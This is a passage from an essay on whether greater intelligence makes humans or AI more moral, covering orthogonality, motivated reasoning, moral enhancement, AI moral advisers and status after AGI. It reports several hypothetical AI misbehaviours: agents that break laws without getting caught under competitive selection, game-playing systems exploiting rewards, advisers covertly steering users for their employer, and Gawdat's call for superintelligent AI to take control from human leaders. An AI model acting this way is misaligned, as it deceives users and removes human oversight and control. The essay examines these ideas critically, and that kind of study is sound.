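If all three premises are true, a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. Philosophers call the first moral realism and the third moral internalism. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both, but he notes that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the actual share would be lower.

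Many internalists also hold a weaker view than the argument needs. They say that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that other motives can defeat the moral one. A superintelligence might not be psychologically normal, and even many normal people stay at home when they know they should visit a sick relative.

Dung nevertheless grants the third premise in its strong form, and argues that it still would not protect us. A professor might teach ethics superbly and give his friends excellent moral advice, but feel no inclination to follow it himself. Strong internalists accept that such a man could exist, but say that he doesn't really judge that he ought to keep his promises, and is only using the word "ought" as other people use it. They would also say that an AI that called killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips was not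 making a sincere moral judgement, but the AI would still have killed everyone.

A defender of Häggström's argument could answer that this AI must lack some moral knowledge, contrary to the second premise. The question is then whether lacking that knowledge is a failure of intelligence. Dung thinks it isn't, because the AI's judgements fall short of moral knowledge only in failing to motivate it, however well it reasons. A definition of intelligence like Stoddard's would count this as a failure, but the AI would be just as good at planning, and just as dangerous, whichever definition we used. If an agent can know moral facts without being moved by them, making it more intelligent may improve its moral advice but gives us no reason to expect it to behave better.

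Dung cites reinforcement learning as evidence that skill and goals can vary independently in practice. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and developers can reward almost anything. Systems have become superhuman at scoring points in video games, sometimes by moving in circles forever to collect the same rewards. Their goals became no more sensible as their skill improved. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to handle the whole range of real-world tasks under any reward at all. The argument is also less clear for systems that learn in other ways, such as language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing before they learn from rewards.

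### How people defend what they already think

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt revived much of Hume's account of human motives and added experimental evidence. He and his colleagues told people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most people called this wrong. Many gave reasons that the story had already ruled out, such as the risk of birth defects. When the interviewer pointed this out, they kept their verdict and admitted that they couldn't explain it. Haidt concluded that people usually make moral judgements by quick intuition and then reason to defend them, much as a lawyer defends a client. Edward Royzman and colleagues later found that many participants did not believe the siblings would escape harm, so some of them had better reasons for their verdict than Haidt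 recognised.

If Haidt is right, cleverer people should reach much the same moral judgments as others who share their intuitions, but find more reasons for those judgments. This would make them harder to talk out of a selfish intuition, but not necessarily more selfish, since intuitions can also be generous. Haidt thinks people rarely change their minds by reflecting on their own, but that a friend's argument, or just the friend's disapproval, can give them a new intuition.

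In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved so that people could persuade others and judge other people's arguments, which would explain why it works so badly in private. Someone preparing a case has little use for objections to it, so people are lazy and biased when they look for reasons of their own. They are much more demanding when they listen, because accepting a bad argument could harm them. This theory implies that a cleverer person thinking alone would mostly get better at defending her first opinion. In a debate, she would also be better at finding flaws in other people's arguments, and they might find the flaws in hers.

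Groups correct errors when they solve logic puzzles. In the Wason selection task, people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. David Moshman and Molly Geil found in 1998 that 9% of students working alone chose correctly, compared with 75% of groups that discussed the task. This is good evidence against the idea that reasoning produces only excuses. A hunter with a bad argument for taking more meat won't persuade the others if they can spot the flaw, and clever hunters will spot it sooner. The finding also fits Kunda's view that people drop a conclusion they cannot justify to a dispassionate observer.

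But the card puzzle has an answer that people can prove to each other, and nobody in the group loses money by accepting it. Disputes about what people owe each other often lack both features. Who takes part also matters. If the shareholders of a polluting factory discuss whether to install filters, they may well give each other better excuses, because the people who breathe the smoke are not part of the discussion.

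The biologist Robert Trivers has a less cooperative explanation of why people believe what suits them. In his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, he suggested that people deceive themselves because this helps them deceive others. Someone who believes his own story doesn't have to hide a liar's nervousness or remember what is really true. The economists Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested part of this idea. They told some participants they could earn money by convincing others they had done well in an intelligence test. These participants became more overconfident about their results, and their confidence made them more persuasive.

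Trivers's theory makes a less clear prediction about cleverer people. They could invent self-serving stories that are harder to fault, but they could also keep track of an ordinary lie more easily and so have less need to believe it. If everyone became cleverer, listeners would catch more lies, and self-deception would become more useful again. On this theory, arguing with others does not reliably cure self-deception, since the prospect of persuading someone made Schwardmann and van der Weele's participants overconfident. Arguing should work better when listeners can check the facts, for example by asking to see the test scores.

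### Obedient AI and competing AI

If intelligence serves existing motives, an AI system that does what its user wants will mostly make the user better at getting what they already want. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett therefore distinguishes AI alignment, in the sense of getting AI systems to do what people want, from moral achievement. He predicts that people with aligned AI will use it mainly to increase their own consumption. As evidence, he notes that the median American household in 2019 devoted only 3.1% of its spending to voluntary gifts and charity, and most of the rest to things like housing and vehicles. People today are many times richer than their ancestors, he says, but they still care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends. Companies could try to sell benevolent AI instead, but he doubts they would find many buyers, because employers want workers who work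 for them and not for all sentient life.

Barnett does not think this kind of selfishness is automatically bad. If everyone is rich, spending money on themselves is not obviously worse than spending it on each other. He worries more about those who have no money to spend, such as farm animals. Many people dislike the animals' suffering but eat meat anyway. If AI systems could suffer, and suffering made them more productive, he thinks their owners might accept that too.

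One reply is that people may run out of selfish desires to satisfy, so the very rich would spend most of their remaining wealth on moral causes. Barnett answers that people today do not obviously give away a larger share of their income than their much poorer ancestors did. But the total given may matter more than the share. If incomes rose tenfold and people still gave away 3%, charities would receive ten times as much. New technology might also make some moral aims so cheap that hardly anyone would have to sacrifice anything for them, as a good, inexpensive substitute for meat would. Barnett accepts that this could happen but warns against counting on it.

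People also want help resisting their own impulses. Someone might buy an AI system that gets them to stick to an exercise plan, and voters might choose one that limits everyone's selfishness for the sake of their grandchildren. Voters already do something similar with taxes, which a figure for voluntary gifts leaves out. This reply is fair for voters' own families and fellow citizens, but weaker for animals, whose treatment voters could have improved long ago.

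Barnett assumes that AI systems will do what their users want. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition could favour systems that don't. Natural selection can act on things without genes, as long as they vary, their copies resemble the originals, and some varieties spread faster than others. AI systems could meet all these conditions. Suppose that some companies instruct their AI agents not to break the law, while others instruct theirs not to get caught. The second kind have more options, so they will sometimes earn more, and other companies will copy them. Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if it behaves in ways that spread it at other people's expense, whether or not it has any intentions. A few careful developers would not solve the problem, because others would build less scrupulous systems and take their customers.

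This goes further than the orthogonality thesis, which is neutral about which goals are likely. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that developing AI is more like domesticating animals. People decide which systems to copy, as breeders decide which dogs to breed, and even in a ruthless market they may prefer obedient, unaggressive systems. Barnett's remark about employers supports this argument. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be dangerous if they reproduced without human supervision.

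The comparison with dogs holds as long as owners can see how their AI agents behave. A breeder soon notices a dog that bites, but a company whose AI agent quietly breaks the rules may notice only the profit. The company may also prefer not to look closely, like the choosers who didn't press the button. Hendrycks himself thinks people can counter these pressures by designing the agents' motives carefully, restricting what they can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

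### Inferring good motives from intelligence

Many people seem to expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, report nine preregistered experiments on this with 3,895 participants recruited in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, participants read that experts had rated the intelligence of either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom as extremely high or very low. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave the unintelligent AI an average of 2.55 for morality and the intelligent one 3.49. Tom's average rose from 4.25 to 4.85. Participants still rated the intelligent AI as less moral than the average person.

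These participants might have meant only that a clever AI understands moral rules better, which Dung would accept. Myers and Everett therefore asked later participants separately about moral competence, such as knowing what people consider wrong, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. They also told participants to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve one's goals, which is close to Bostrom's definition. In one of these experiments, 362 people rated an agent of very low intelligence, read about a breakthrough that made it vastly more intelligent, and rated it again. For Tom, the breakthrough was a pill. The average ratings out of 7 were:

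| | AI before | AI after | Tom before | Tom after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 2.22 | 4.73 | 3.22 | 5.63 |
| Moral motivation | 2.76 | 4.51 | 3.94 | 4.78 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.48 | 4.52 | 4.29 | 4.48 |
| Danger | 4.68 | 4.31 | 3.33 | 3.87 |

Participants expected both competence and motivation to improve, although the definition of intelligence gave them no reason to. They expected competence to improve more. The AI's motivation rating rose about twice as much as Tom's. Trust in the AI rose by two points, while trust in Tom hardly changed.

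The effect is probably smaller for the AI systems that people use. An AI of very low intelligence may hardly seem to have motives, which leaves its morality rating a lot of room to rise. In a pilot study, Myers and Everett instead started with an AI comparable to ChatGPT and made it superintelligent. Its morality rating rose only from 3.22 to 3.46, and trust fell slightly, from 3.82 to 3.64. Participants in all nine experiments also only read descriptions and never had to rely on the machine.

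Myers and Everett call the inference a "moral illusion", which is a little strong. They acknowledge that more capable AI models tend to agree better with human moral judgements, and that the orthogonality thesis allows for this. They attribute this tendency largely to developers' safety training. Someone who assumes that a clever chatbot is well behaved may therefore often be right, but would assume the same of an equally clever system whose developers had skipped that training. Participants expected the pill to improve Tom's motives too, but they rated him as more dangerous after he took it, though still less dangerous than the AI.

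## The view that moral motives have to be trained, with AI as adviser

Philosophers have argued for years about what intelligence pills like Tom's imaginary one would do. In 2008, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu warned that making people more intelligent could end in disaster unless their motives improved too. The bioethicist John Harris replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) that education and better reasoning are the main way to make people behave better.

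### Better reasoning or better motives

Persson and Savulescu start from the claim that great harm is easier to do than equally great good. Science puts the means of mass killing, such as engineered viruses, within reach of more and more people, and drugs that improved people's thinking would speed science up. Among billions of people, a few will want to use those weapons. Faster science therefore makes things worse in one respect until people's motives also improve. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they add that traditional moral education is probably not enough, and they call for research into biological ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

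Harris calls the first claim absurd. In 2009, an airline passenger named Jasper Schuringa jumped on a man who was trying to blow up a plane carrying 290 people, and probably saved everyone on board within moments. Persson and Savulescu answer that he could do so only because someone else had brought a bomb. Most drivers could plough into a crowd on any day, but may never have a chance to rescue as many people. This is a convincing argument that chances to kill are more common than chances to save, but hardly any drivers want to kill, and rare murderers tell us little about ordinary selfishness. Persson and Savulescu also mention in passing that most people in rich countries could save over a thousand lives by donating to effective charities, and the fact that so few try probably illustrates their worry better.

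Harris thinks many bad motives rest on mistakes. He says that disliking a racial group, unlike disliking spiders, usually involves false beliefs or careless generalisations, which education can correct. Racism has declined greatly over the past century without drugs. He also doubts that a drug could weaken only the bad aversions. It might leave people less angry at someone who tortured their friends, and he thinks morality needs that anger.

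Persson and Savulescu agree that education helps against racism, but suspect that it often leaves a hostility that flares up when conditions get worse, as it did in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. Their main reply is that more knowledge seems useless against weakness of will, because the person already knows what to do. Harris himself admits that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should. Still, a woman who expects to be tempted to keep her money can set up a monthly donation in advance, and intelligence may help her think of it, but she will only bother if she already cares about giving.

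They also claim that people have improved little morally since Confucius and Socrates, at least compared with technology. Yet the same article quotes Pinker's estimate that twentieth-century wars would have killed two billion people, instead of 100 million, at the rates typical of tribal societies. This twentyfold difference may be due more to states keeping the peace than to people becoming kinder, but that would still mean conduct can improve a great deal without anyone altering human biology.

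The two sides later moved closer together. Harris argued in *How to be Good* that people don't need more sympathy, only to know what is right and that they ought to do it. He thought weak-willed people needed something more like "stiffening the sinews". Persson and Savulescu (2016) reply in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* that this can only mean strengthening these people's motives, as they had proposed. They seem to be right. They also grant that sympathy needs to be guided by judgement, since it favours suffering that people can see over suffering far away.

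The remaining dispute is mostly about freedom. Harris argues that there is no virtue in doing what you must, so good people have to be free to do wrong. Persson and Savulescu answer that someone with stronger moral motives would be no less free than a naturally kind person is today. They imagine a "God Machine", a computer that reads everyone's mind and changes it whenever someone is about to decide to murder, torture or rape. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) disputes whether anything that stops people from choosing to try to be good could count as moral enhancement. In *Enharrisment*, Persson and Savulescu agree that the machine would not count as moral enhancement, but say it might still be justified. The machine's potential victims would probably agree, as long as they trusted whoever controlled it.

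### Less self-interest and more capacity

In *Moral Enhancement Should Target Self-Interest and Cognitive Capacity* (2017), the political scientist Rafael Ahlskog proposes improving people's thinking and their motives together, but he would reduce self-interest instead of adding sympathy. People have limited money, time and attention, so someone who becomes more devoted to her family may do less for strangers. The drug MDMA, for example, seems to increase empathy towards friends but not towards strangers.

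In Ahlskog's model, a person divides a total G into three parts: g₁ for herself, g₂ for people close to her and g₃ for everyone else. The weights s, n and w measure how much she cares about each. She chooses the division that maximises

s√g₁ + n√g₂ + w√g₃.

The square roots mean that each extra dollar matters less than the one before. At the best division, one more dollar is worth the same to her wherever it goes, so s/√g₁ = n/√g₂ = w/√g₃. Each part is therefore proportional to the square of its weight. If she has $1,400 and her weights are 3, 2 and 1, the squares are 9, 4 and 1, and she spends $900 on herself, $400 on family and friends, and $100 on strangers. The table shows the amounts, rounded to the nearest dollar, when one or two things change.

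| | Herself | Family and friends | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 900 | 400 | 100 |
| Care for family and friends rises from 2 to 3 | 663 | 663 | 74 |
| Self-interest falls from 3 to 2 | 622 | 622 | 156 |
| Total doubles | 1,800 | 800 | 200 |
| Self-interest falls and total doubles | 1,244 | 1,244 | 311 |

Ahlskog treats cognitive capacity as part of the total. Someone who can think more can spend more thought on everyone she already cares about.

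The model's weakness is that people in it can only divide what is theirs, while intelligence can also help people take from others. Ahlskog notes that extra capacity would make people who want to harm others more dangerous, but a person who merely didn't care about strangers could also use it to cheat them. He leaves out people with no moral feelings at all, so his proposal would not stop Persson and Savulescu's terrorists. He has in mind problems like climate change and antibiotic resistance, where many ordinary selfish choices add up, as in the public goods game.

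Ahlskog is fairly modest about the evidence. In one set of experiments, grand natural scenery gave people a smaller sense of self and made them behave more prosocially. In two others, people who had practised mindfulness for some weeks were more likely to give up their chair to someone who needed it. Some studies of psilocybin, the psychedelic in certain mushrooms, found increases in altruism that lasted more than a year. Ahlskog thinks all these might work by weakening the sense of self, but accepts that meditation may work differently. Another problem is that participants in the drug studies can usually tell whether they took a psychedelic. He calls the evidence for the cognitive half of his proposal "largely insufficient", and no study he cites tested both halves together. He also points out that making people less self-interested could be bad for them.

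### One mistake and three advisers

Savulescu has also worked on a method that needs no drugs. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) argue that people fall short of their own moral standards when they lack facts or the time to consider them, apply their principles inconsistently, or fail to act on good judgements. An artificial moral adviser, an AI system meant to help its user make better moral judgements or behave better, could supply facts and check for consistency, but it is less obvious how it would get anyone to act.

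Suppose Maria leaves a digit out of a client's quotation, and the mistake costs her firm $20,000. Her manager blames Daniel, who worked on the same contract, and gives him a written warning. Maria, who has slept badly and hopes to be promoted next month, asks an AI adviser whether to admit the mistake was hers.

*Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement* (Klincewicz, 2016) describes a system, designed by Savulescu and Hannah Maslen, that would watch for conditions that bias people's judgement. It would monitor the surroundings, alert the user to moral issues, give advice and observe what she does. Lack of sleep seems to make people more willing to sacrifice one person for a greater overall benefit, so the system would warn a sleep-deprived Maria that her judgement tonight may not match her lasting principles. That could be useful if she had just persuaded herself that her family's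 gain outweighs a warning on Daniel's file.

Maria would also have given each of her values a weight from 0 to 1 beforehand. The system scores each option on each value, from −1 if the option fully compromises the value to 1 if it fully upholds it. Suppose Maria gave fairness a weight of 1 and family 0.5, and the system adds up the weighted scores. Owning up is fair but may cost her family the extra income, so it gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Keeping quiet gets −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the system recommends owning up.

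If Maria had given family a weight of 1 and fairness a weight of 0.5, the system would have used the same arithmetic and advised her to keep quiet. Savulescu and Maslen would also let the system adjust the weights to fit what the user does. If Maria ignored its advice and let Daniel take the blame, it could lower the weight on fairness, and its next recommendation would be more lenient, even though it was meant to correct such lapses.

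Klincewicz objects that even sincere values may not help. He imagines John, a racist who gives justice the highest possible weight. John sees a police officer verbally abuse a Chinese person, and his adviser tells him to report it. He doesn't, because he thinks Chinese people don't count in this situation. Klincewicz would prefer a system that presents arguments from ethical theories and might persuade John that he is wrong. Klincewicz thinks it could succeed where a person would fail, partly because people trust automated systems more than they should. That misplaced trust would help a bad argument just as much.

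The adviser that Giubilini and Savulescu propose applies the user's principles for her. They take the idea from the philosopher Roderick Firth, who imagined an ideal observer with all the facts, no personal stake and perfect consistency. Unlike Firth's observer, their adviser starts from each user's values, so its advice takes the form "if these are your principles, then you ought to do this". It could ask the user about her principles, store her answers and rank her options by how well they fit those principles.

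Maria might have told the AI adviser months ago that nobody should take the blame for someone else's mistake. It could look up the firm's rules, find that the warning will cost Daniel his bonus, and rank telling the manager tomorrow above giving an anonymous hint, with silence last. The main advantage is that Maria stated her principle before she had anything to lose by it, unlike the dividers in Konow's letter-folding experiment, whose own money was at stake.

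Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, doubt that people have such a stable set of principles to enter. People's moral priorities change with experience and with how they see a situation, and there is no moment when they can report their true values free of bias. Liu and colleagues think this flexibility is partly good, because new situations call for new priorities. They generally do, but if Maria's belief in fairness weakens just when it threatens her promotion, she has some reason to distrust the change. Giubilini, Savulescu and others have since suggested training a language model on a user's own writing, so that it could follow the user's values as they shift. The model would have to distinguish a change of mind from an excuse, which is hard even for people who know the user well.

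The philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers propose the third design, an assistant that questions its user as Socrates questioned his fellow Athenians. Jon Rueda, who has written in favour of the idea, explains in *Can AI Help Us Be Better People?* (Nautilus, 2023) that the assistant would help people consider the facts and reason more coherently, but wouldn't tell them what is right.

Maria might begin by saying that she needn't own up because Daniel should have checked the quotation. The assistant asks whether he ever saw it, which he didn't. She says the firm will have forgotten the matter in a month, and the assistant asks whether Daniel will have forgotten it too. Then it asks what she would expect of him if he had made the mistake and she had received the warning. Maria may run out of excuses and, if Kunda is right, change her mind. But she can also close the app, or come up with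 a better excuse because the questions have shown her where the first was weak.

### Being told, understanding and acting

Lara and Deckers's approach has found support among people who worry that advisers would weaken their users' judgement. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, argue that advisers should inspire people, not command them. A friend who points to the window lets you see for yourself that it is raining, whereas you have to trust one who only tells you. They think an adviser that only gives instructions leaves people with correct answers they don't understand and can't apply to new cases. People who always ask a machine what to do may get worse at judging for themselves, just as drivers who always use satellite navigation may lose their sense of direction. *Limitations of Computational Morality* cites a similar point by the philosopher Sven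 Nyholm, that it is easier to use AI to act as if one were more intelligent than to become more intelligent.

On this view, both of Savulescu's designs are too close to commands. Maria chooses her values once and then mostly has to decide whether to obey. This criticism seems a little unfair to Giubilini and Savulescu, whose adviser could explain which principle led to its recommendation and suggest values she hadn't considered. Landes and colleagues accept that statements can inspire too, if the user treats them as something to think about. They admit that it would be hard to get people to take an adviser seriously without simply doing what it says.

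How much deference matters depends on the purpose. Landes and colleagues care mainly about whether the user becomes a better person. Daniel might care more about whether Maria speaks to the manager, and be grateful to a machine that got her to do it, even if she never understood why she should. Deference is more dangerous when the advice is wrong, or when she has to decide quickly without the machine.

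Landes and colleagues also define moral enhancement as improving people's motives, and it is unclear whether Socratic questions would do that. Their arguments mostly show that people understand something better when they work it out for themselves, but Persson and Savulescu's complaint was that understanding isn't enough. Maria probably knew before she opened the app that she should own up. She may need courage more than arguments, and an assistant that helped her write a short message to her manager might do more good than ten more questions. But a question about how Daniel told his family could make her feel something she had been avoiding. Philosophers can't settle whether this happens often enough to change people's conduct.

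In *AI Moral Enhancement* (2023), Richard Volkman and Katleen Gabriels object to treating an AI as an oracle that already has the right answers, because people are still working out much of morality. They propose several AI mentors instead, each trained in a different wisdom tradition. A Stoic mentor might ask Maria why she lets a promotion matter so much, and a Confucian one what she owes her colleagues. If mentors who disagreed about most things all thought she should speak up, she would find it harder to dismiss them. But if they disagreed about this too, she could pick the one she liked best. Liu and colleagues make a related comparison with Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man who couldn't decide whether to go to war or stay at home. Sartre remarked that people who choose an adviser usually have some idea of what advice they will get.

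More recent work tends to follow these critics. *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor* proposes combining several language models in one adviser and draws on reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting one's principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports that scholars similarly prefer advisers that encourage reflection over ones that issue rulings.

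All these designs assume that the adviser is on the user's side, or at least on the side of morality. Rueda worries about what will happen to the data from such conversations, and that AI could manipulate people. Maria has just confessed to a $20,000 mistake, and if her employer provides the assistant, her manager may be able to read the confession. A company that sells advisers by subscription has an incentive to flatter its customers. The Socratic assistant may be the hardest of the three to check. If the firm feared a lawsuit from the client, it could have the assistant ask Maria how a scandal would affect her colleagues' jobs, and never ask about Daniel. She would think she had reached the conclusion by herself, whereas she could disagree with an adviser that openly told her to keep quiet.

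## The view that AI could make status-seeking pointless

Even with an AI adviser, Maria would have just as much to lose by owning up. She might still miss the promotion, along with the extra income and her colleagues' respect. Some people hope AI will make getting ahead of others not worth much effort, even if nobody's motives improve. Machines might make goods so cheap that nobody has to compete for them. They might become so capable that it hardly matters which humans are the most capable. Or AI companions, or changes to people's own minds, might provide the security that people now seek in others' approval. The writers discussed here expect status-seeking to matter less or take up less of people's time, but none predicts that it will disappear.

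### Plenty

Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of the research laboratory Google X, makes the most sweeping promises. In an August 2025 interview with the podcast host Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he said that making almost anything could cost nearly nothing once robots do the work and energy is almost free. In an interview with Thought Economics about an earlier book, he imagined picking an apple from one tree and an iPhone from the next. He would also use this abundance to pacify powerful people, giving them as many cars and yachts as they like and asking them to stop harming others.

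Gawdat thinks people mostly learn greed and ego. He says that after the Second World War, American manufacturers had sold most families everything they needed, and then had to persuade them that it wasn't enough. He also says people want Ferraris because advertisers keep selling them, and that nobody would care about Ferraris if everyone had one. He is probably right about Ferraris, but people who had bought one to stand out would then look for something else. Bartlett suggested that billionaires really want status and that money only stands in for it. He thought people would always want more power, even if superintelligence made money irrelevant, and that there would still be wars. Gawdat replied that there would be more wars.

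He predicts 12 to 15 years of dystopia before plenty arrives, with a clear decline from 2027, as leaders use AI to gain power over everyone else. He thinks that even if people had all they needed, a few would insist on making money and would crush the rest. His solution is for AI to take over from them. Fortune (2025) reported his view that AI might replace even "evil" government leaders. He returned to the podcast in June 2026 for The Diary Of CEO's *Tech Whistleblower* (2026). According to the programme's description, he wants a machine smarter than all of humanity to take control.

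Gawdat expects such a machine to be kind because he thinks that intelligence creates order with as little waste as possible, and that killing people is wasteful. But what counts as waste depends on the goal, and factory farms waste very little without being kind. His case therefore needs a benevolent ruler as well as abundance, and to argue that the ruler would be benevolent, he relies on the disputed idea that intelligence makes agents good.

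*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, sets out a more careful version of the argument, drawn from economics, though they find it only partly convincing. It explains why very rich people might turn to moral causes, as one reply to Barnett supposed. A second car is less useful to its owner than the first, and a tenth is hardly useful at all, but the tenth mosquito net can protect a child as well as the first did. Moorhouse and MacAskill think advanced AI could make the people who decide society's future millions or even billions of times richer than people are today, so even those who care only weakly about others might end up spending almost all their money on helping them.

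An invented example shows how much this depends on one assumption. Suppose Anna keeps c thousand dollars, gives away g thousand, and chooses the split that maximises

ln(c) + g/100.

Because of the logarithm, another thousand dollars kept adds only about 1/c to her satisfaction, while another thousand given away always adds 1/100. She therefore keeps everything until she has $100,000 and gives away whatever she has beyond that. Ben cares about others too, but for him the satisfaction of giving also tapers off. He maximises

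ln(c) + 0.05 ln(g).

If he keeps c thousand and gives away g thousand, another thousand kept adds about 1/c to his satisfaction, and another thousand given away adds about 0.05/g. These are equal at his best split, so he gives a twentieth of what he keeps, which is about 4.8% of the total however rich he is.

| Wealth | Anna gives | Ben gives |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | nothing | $2,400 |
| $200,000 | $100,000 | $9,500 |
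| $1 million | $900,000 | $47,600 |
| $1 billion | $999.9 million | $47.6 million |

Ben looks more generous than Anna at $50,000, so people's present giving makes it hard to tell what they would do with a fortune. Today's billionaires give away only a modest share of their income, which is more like Ben's behavior than Anna's. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this as weak evidence against the argument.

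Anna's generosity also depends on her having no selfish want that stays strong as she gets richer. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want ever more shrines to their own image. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* suggests that people might collect galaxies like stamps. Suppose Anna takes up this hobby, and every thousand dollars she spends on it adds 1/50 to her satisfaction. She will keep $50,000 for ordinary living, spend the rest on galaxies and give nothing, however rich she becomes. Very rich people will spend most of their money on whichever want weakens most slowly as they satisfy it, and that may be a hobby, a rivalry or a misguided ideology.

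The timing of any agreement about future wealth could matter for the same reason. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people who want comfort first and galaxies second might settle for comfort if everyone bargained now, while they still lack it. Once they are very rich, only more galaxies will satisfy them. Overall, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect people to spend a larger share of their resources on others than they do today, but see no strong reason to think that share will be more than half.

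### Being outranked by machines

Gawdat also thinks AI will make differences in ability between people irrelevant, so that "all of us suddenly become equal". In 2025, he estimated that AI tools already added 50 to 80 points to his IQ, and he imagined them adding 4,000 within three years. Someone who started with 100 would then have 4,100 and someone who started with 130 would have 4,130, a difference he considers too small to matter.

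Gawdat's arithmetic is shaky because an IQ score only compares a person with other people, whose average the testers set at 100. It is unclear what a score of 4,100 would mean, and if everyone got the same help, the average would still be 100. Gawdat presumably means that anyone with enough help could do almost any mental task as well as anyone else. That might well make people less proud of being clever, just as few people now take pride in doing long division.

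But people can still be ranked when the gaps between them are small. Sprinters may finish within hundredths of a second of each other, but only one wins the gold medal. People also may not get equal help from AI. Gawdat himself expects whoever owns the AI platforms to keep the money and the power.

People can also leave machines out of the comparison. Human chess, for example, survived the world champion's 1997 loss to IBM's computer Deep Blue. One reader of a post by Barnett on status after AI remarked that Deep Blue does not have high status, and neither do athletes who take drugs. A competitor has to do something impressive within the rules to win admiration, so the reader expected people to ban AI systems from their contests, much as boxers don't fight outside their weight class. Another reader said that nobody would call it a competition if toddlers played basketball with professionals.

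The argument is stronger for status that comes from being needed. Patients admire a good surgeon partly because their lives depend on her. If a machine could do the surgery more safely, she would lose some of that admiration even if she remained the best human surgeon. People would then probably compete more over sport, looks or popularity, where it matters that the competitors are human.

Gawdat told Thought Economics that AI would also break the human ego, because people would have made something smarter than themselves and would need it to like them. Perhaps it would, but people might still compete with each other for status, just as churchgoers who felt very small before God still quarrelled over the best pews.

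### Companions and altered minds

In *We probably won’t just play status games with each other after AGI* (2025), Barnett gives a different reason to doubt that status will dominate the future. He is responding to a common view about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do almost any mental task a person can. On this view, everyone will have enough food and housing, status will be the only scarce thing left, and people will spend most of their time competing for it.

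Barnett expects AI systems to become better friends and partners than humans, because developers can train them to be patient, funny and empathetic. He asks people who say they could never regard a machine as a real friend to imagine discovering that their closest friend had been a robot all along. He suspects most people would be very confused but would still care about the friend. He thinks AI systems could eventually make up the vast majority of people's social connections.

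This doesn't yet show that people would care less about status. Barnett expects AI systems to take part in status games as peers and competitors, and someone might badly want his AI friends to admire him more than they admire his neighbour. A commenter on the post, apparently Kaj Sotala (another reader's reply jokes about a future "Kaj Sotala 2"), gives a reason people might care less. He thinks people usually become fixated on status because they are insecure and feel they have to earn acceptance. If AI friends or lovers made them feel deeply safe and loved, they might still enjoy status, but most would no longer find it very important. He compares them to a loving parent who is busy with the family and loses interest in status games.

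One reader predicted that many people would always find a way to feel insecure unless there were radically better techniques for changing minds. The commenter replied with research on attachment, the patterns of trust or anxiety that people bring to close relationships. These patterns can change in adulthood through good experiences with others, but insecure people often behave in ways that provoke bad reactions, and so miss the experiences that would help them. He suggested that an AI companion that never lost patience might break this cycle, but admitted that he could only speculate about how many people it would help.

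Another reader objected that about half the population would always be more insecure than average. That is true but not very worrying, because people can be less secure than average and still feel secure.

A bigger problem is that people care whose approval they get. Another commenter expected AI friends to be too pliable. Developers could train them to seem independent, but they would do it to please users, so the independence would be partly a show. A companion that admires whoever owns it does not quite offer the voluntary respect that gives people status. Its affection might still make people feel secure, as a dog's does. AI companions could therefore help people who chase status out of anxiety, but would do much less for someone who enjoys winning or wants the influence that status brings.

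Barnett also objects that people will not stay human for long. He expects them to upload their minds to computers, enlarge and redesign those minds, and copy themselves into "clans". He finds it absurd to think such beings would still be preoccupied with status games, least of all games with ordinary humans.

They might lose interest in us, but whether they would stop competing with each other depends on which desires they kept. By Dung's reasoning about paperclips, an ambitious man who could redesign his mind would see no point in removing his ambition. One reader pointed out that people often want more intelligence so they can compete for status. If minds can copy themselves, the ambitious ones may also make more copies than the others.

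### What machines cannot make for everyone

John Maynard Keynes raised the main objection to these hopes in *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that people in advanced countries would be four to eight times better off within a century and might work 15 hours a week. He distinguished needs that people feel whatever others have, such as hunger, from needs that people satisfy only by rising above others. He thought growth could soon satisfy the first kind, but the desire for superiority might be insatiable, because the better off everyone becomes, the more a person needs in order to stand out.

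Keynes was still optimistic, and thought most people would turn to the art of living once they no longer had to struggle to meet their needs. Incomes in rich countries have risen about as much as he expected, but most full-time employees there still work more than twice the 15 hours a week he predicted. The desire for superiority may be one reason, but people have also wanted better medicine and warmer homes, and some like their jobs.

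Fred Hirsch developed the idea in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), which introduced the term "positional goods". He compared people who pursue such goods to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better. A university degree helps someone get a good job partly because other applicants don't have one. When most of them do, employers start asking for a second degree, and students spend more years studying to compete for the same jobs. Some positional goods are physically scarce. Robots could build a million identical lake houses but could not put them all on the same quiet lake.

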